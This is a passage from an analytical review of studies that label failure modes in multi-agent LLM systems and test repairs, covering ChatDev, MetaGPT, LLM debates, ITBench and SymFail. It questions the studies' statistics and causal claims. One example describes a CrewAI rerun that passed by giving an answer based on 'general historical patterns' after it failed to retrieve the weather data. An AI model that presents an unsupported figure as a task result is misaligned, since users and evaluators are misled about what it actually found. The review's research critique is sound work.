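| 1.3 Step repetition | 20% | 20% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5.6% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 10% | 15% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
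| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 10% | 10% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 20% | 25% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Labels per run, all modes | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

Failed runs have slightly more labels than successful ones. However, MetaGPT's successful runs are labeled as disobeying the task specification twice as often as its failed ones. A program may break a stated requirement and still satisfy the person who checks it, or some of the labels may be wrong.

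The groups are also small. The percentages fit 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. Both total 30 runs, which matches the number listed for each system in the human-checked part of the dataset. MetaGPT's odd result therefore comes from the label appearing in 4 of 12 successes and 3 of 18 failures. If two fewer successes had the label, the rates would be equal.

The researchers call some modes more "fatal" than others and give two examples that appear almost exclusively in failed runs: unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding. But the case for information withholding rests on one run per system (5% of 20 runs and 5.6% of 18). Two-thirds of the ChatDev runs failed, so a label placed on one run at random would land on a failure two times in three. Unawareness of termination conditions has two runs per system, and chance alone would put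 both among the failures 44% of the time for ChatDev and 35% for MetaGPT. Loss of conversation history, conversation reset and premature termination have exactly the same figures as information withholding, so they could be called fatal on the same evidence.

When the percentages are converted to counts, each of the 14 modes occurs in exactly as many ChatDev runs as MetaGPT runs, for example 7 for disobeying the task specification, 6 for step repetition and 7 for incorrect verification. The same researchers report elsewhere that MetaGPT has 60–68% fewer specification and misalignment failures than ChatDev, so two independent sets of labels would be very unlikely to match this closely. The most likely explanation is that the analysis paired one set of labels with both systems' outcomes. If so, it compared at least one system's outcomes with labels from another system's runs, which would hide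 any real association between them.

### Errors in successful debates

Pitre and colleagues used a much larger sample, having a model list the errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, drawn evenly from six datasets. The model didn't know the outcome, had to quote evidence for each error, and could return an empty list. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates and an average of 2.4 errors per debate. The researchers then compared these debates with 2,277 failed ones from the same datasets.

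| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Tool and evidence use | 39% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% | 2.6 |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% | 3.6 |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% | 3.5 |
| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 8% | 60% | 7.5 |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that the key difference is whether agents recover from their mistakes, not whether they make any. The equal rates of reasoning errors in successful and failed debates don't quite support this, because both groups contain only debates that went past the first round. This excludes debates in which every agent reasoned correctly from the start and agreed at once. Reasoning errors may therefore distinguish successes from failures quite well across all debates, even though they don't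 in this sample.

The agents' own answers, which need no labels, suggest that early mistakes matter a lot. About 61% of the debates on the six datasets began with most agents wrong, and only a third of those reached the right answer. When most agents began with the right answer, the group kept it about 91% of the time.

The failed and successful debates also had different labeling prompts, and only the prompt for failed debates presupposed failure. Communication errors appeared almost twice as common in successes (34.6%) as in failures (18.4%), which the researchers attribute mostly to minor issues that only the prompt for successes picked up. They therefore interpret only large differences between the two groups.

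Some of the large gaps may not be reliable either. To train a model that warns of errors before they occur, Pitre and colleagues assembled 152 pairs of debates. Both debates in a pair tackled the same question, but only one reached the right answer. This time one model labeled all 304 debates with the same prompt and without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 debates and failed recovery after disagreement in 136, and each label appeared almost equally often in right and wrong debates.

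This is the fairer of the two comparisons, because the paired runs answer equally difficult questions and the shared prompt gives them the same instructions. Premature consensus had been 3.5 times as common in failures, but here that gap almost disappeared. Inconsistent labeling may have hidden part of a real difference, since two separate rounds of labels for premature consensus agreed on only 81% of the debates (κ = 0.62), but it is unlikely to have hidden a 3.5-fold difference.

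Persistent wrong framing has the largest ratio, 7.5, but it wasn't among the errors in the paired test. It also comes close to describing the outcome, because a group that keeps a flawed interpretation to the end will usually give a wrong answer. Developers may therefore learn little from the ratio about what they could have changed earlier in the debate.

### Verification failures in infrastructure diagnosis

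The third comparison uses ITBench, a benchmark in which a single agent diagnoses faults in computer infrastructure. Cemri, Pan and colleagues published the first MAST analysis of it in December 2025, and Sebin and colleagues published a fuller account in February 2026. Their most prominent result is that one model had 2.6 failure modes per failed run and another had 5.3. This compares only failed runs, so it can't show which modes separate failure from success.

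Sebin and colleagues compare each model's successful and failed runs and sort the modes into "fatal" and "non-fatal". The non-fatal modes include step repetition, which occurs in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Some of this repetition may be useful, since an engineer may query the same metric several times to see whether a fix has worked. MAST defines step repetition as *unnecessary* repetition, so if many of the repeated steps were useful checks, many of those labels are false. Jha and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that most of the repeated tool calls in their own runs were retries of failed calls, with no evidence of useful re-analysis. The label may cover both sensible checks and wasted effort that need not make a run fail.

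Sebin and colleagues describe incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but also list it among the modes from which a system can recover. Figures from Jha and colleagues suggest that both descriptions can be true. The two papers probably analyze largely the same runs, since 35 scenarios attempted three times each make the 105 runs that Sebin and colleagues report for two of the models.

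How dangerous a label is depends on more than its frequency in failures. If a fraction $f$ of runs fail, and the label occurs in a fraction $p_F$ of the failures and $p_S$ of the successes, then the chance that a run with the label fails is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{p_F f}{p_F f + p_S (1-f)}.$$

The next table applies this to incorrect verification. For the three ITBench models, average recall (the share of true root causes that the agent named) is used in place of the success rate, so the last two columns are rough.

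| System or model | Successes with the label | Failures with the label | Failure rate, all runs | Failure rate, runs with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 20% | 25% | 67% | 71% |
| MetaGPT | 17% | 28% | 60% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 66% | about 25% | about 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 43% | 83% | about 71% | about 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 94% | about 88% | about 93% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the incorrect verification label is strongly associated with failure. About 60% of runs with the label fail, compared with about 11% of runs without it, but roughly four in ten runs with the label still succeed. Almost all of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs have the label, but its failure rate is only about five percentage points higher with the label than without it, because nearly all of its runs fail anyway.

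The MAST researchers had called verification faults non-fatal because they appear frequently in successful runs, while Jha and colleagues call them strongly predictive of failure. The conflict is partly about wording, since a fault can be common in successful runs and still much more common in failed ones, as verification faults are for Kimi-K2. Incorrect verification is also somewhat more common in failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT.

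There is real disagreement about the size of the gap, and the small sample explains some of it. Two of the ten successful ChatDev runs had the label, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 51%. If the analysis did attach one system's labels to the other's outcomes, the gap for at least one system is meaningless.

But sampling error can't explain why only a quarter of ChatDev's failures have the incorrect verification label, compared with 66% to 94% on ITBench. Verification works differently in the two. An ITBench agent checks its own diagnosis, and if it submits a wrong one, it has almost always accepted it on weak evidence, which a reader of the trace could reasonably call incorrect verification every time. ChatDev has a separate reviewer and tester, and annotators can judge their work without knowing whether the final program was right.

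The labeling may also have differed. The MAST researchers hid the outcome from the model that labeled the ChatDev and MetaGPT runs, and Jha and colleagues don't report doing so. If a labeling model is given the outcome, it could easily infer from a wrong diagnosis that the agent checked it badly.

Even an accurate label, assigned without knowledge of the outcome, can be more common in failures without marking their cause, because difficult tasks tend to produce both more labels and more failures. In the MAST data, AG2 with GPT-4o averaged about 2.2 labels per run on school mathematics, 2.7 on general-knowledge questions and 3.1 on olympiad problems. A pool that mixed these tasks would show more labels in failures even if none of the labelled problems caused a failure. Pitre and colleagues' paired debates avoid this problem, and ITBench could too. Gemini 3 Flash diagnosed 89% of the ITBench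 scenarios correctly at least once but only 51% every time. In the 38% that it diagnosed correctly only some of the time, researchers could compare its successes and failures on the same fault.

### Repairs guided by MAST labels

A repair is in principle a better test than a comparison, because the researcher changes something and observes the result. The MAST researchers tried two repairs on ChatDev after reading its traces and noticing that the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early, which counts as disobeying its role (1.2). In the first, they rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look at edge cases. The number of programming tasks solved rose from 8 to 11 out of 32 (25.0% to 34.4%). In the second, they had ChatDev repeat the whole process until the chief technology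 officer agent confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, and it solved 13.

Disobeying a role accounts for only 1.5% of all MAST labels and doesn't occur in any of the 60 ChatDev and MetaGPT runs in the comparison with successes, so a developer who picked repairs by label frequency would not have started with it. The gain may also have come from the new instructions to the checking agents, since the researchers made both changes together.

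The repairs to AG2 were less consistent. With GPT-4, on 200 mathematics problems, a clearer prompt with a verification section raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, however, the split worked almost as well as the new prompt (88.8% against 89.0%). After the repairs, a range of failure modes were labelled less often in both systems. The faults may have been linked, or better runs may simply have fewer faults of every kind.

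None of these experiments had a control in which someone made an equally large change without looking at the labels. They show that the systems could be improved, but not that the labels helped anyone find the improvements.

### Repairing SymFail's failures

*Repair or Resample?* does have such controls. Luan and colleagues tested whether repairs correct the original fault or just give the system another chance to succeed. To measure the role of chance, they took 54 successful runs and reran each task three times with the same settings. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails.

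A rerun can also pass without correcting the original fault. One CrewAI task asked how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. Neither the original run nor the reruns could extract the weather records from the web pages. One rerun still passed with an answer of 30% and a note that the figure relied on general historical patterns.

To reduce the role of luck, the researchers built a tool that records every model response and tool result in a run. It can replay the recording up to a chosen step and let the system continue live from there. Because the earlier steps stay the same, differences in the outcome come from the intervention or from what happens after it.

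An automatic detector chose the steps. Fixed rules flagged possible symptoms from the four SymFail categories, such as a repeated action with no new information or an answer that needed a tool but had no successful tool result to support it. A language model could then confirm or reject each symptom without seeing the correct answer or the verdict on the run. At the first step with a high enough score, the tool replayed the run to that point and inserted a message naming the symptoms, quoting the evidence and asking the agent to reconsider.

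Two controls used the same replay, one at a random step and the other at the last step, with a generic request to check the task and correct any mistake. Three others restarted the whole task up to three times, one with no guidance and two with the previous answer and a prompt to either reflect on it or criticize it.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom-guided message at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% (108 of 536) |
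| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% (37) |
| Full rerun with self-reflection | 3 | 4.29% (23) |
| Full rerun with criticism | 3 | 3.73% (20) |
| Generic message at a random step | 1 | 3.73% (20) |
| Generic message at the last step | 1 | 1.31% (7) |

The symptom-guided method did best with all three frameworks, ranging from 16% for AG2 to 25% for CrewAI.

The full reruns were probably too weak a baseline. Luan and colleagues count 1,021 API calls for the unguided reruns, which is less than one call per attempt, since there must have been at least 1,534 attempts if every unrepaired run used all three. Either the logs are incomplete or many reruns stopped before doing much work. The rerun prompts also asked for only the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which doesn't suit the 70 of the 200 original tasks that required changing something on a website.

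The random-step control is more convincing because it used the same replay tool and was also limited to one attempt. The symptom-guided method repaired more than five times as many runs as this control. Some of the difference may come from correcting the format of answers, since the rules also flagged answers in the wrong format, but the difference is too large to be luck.

This is good evidence that symptom labels can guide action, but it doesn't show that they identify the cause of each failure. The rules can flag a consequence of an error as easily as the error itself, for instance when an agent moves on to its final answer with an earlier error unresolved. A message at that point can save the run even though the error occurred several steps before. A successful repair shows only that the run could still be saved at the chosen step. Repairs at other steps might have worked too, just as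 any of three corrections would have saved the sales report.

Repairs at the highest-scoring steps succeeded only slightly more often than other repairs. The method repaired 24% of the 78 runs with a score of at least 0.95, compared with 19% of the rest. If high scores marked the true causes, the difference should have been much larger. The method also failed to repair 23 of the 37 runs that an unguided rerun repaired.

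The experiment also can't tell developers which part of the method to copy, because the suspicious-step runs differed from the random-step runs in two ways at once:

| | Generic message | Message naming the symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 3.73% | Not tested |
| Suspicious step | Not tested | 20.15% |

Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the 16-point difference could come from choosing a better place to intervene, from telling the agent what looked wrong, or from the two together. If the location accounts for most of the difference, a developer could use the labels to find the right step and then simply ask the agent to try again. If the message accounts for most of it, the evidence it quotes might help at almost any step before the final answer. Testing the two missing combinations of location and message would take 536 more replays each, using the same recorded runs.
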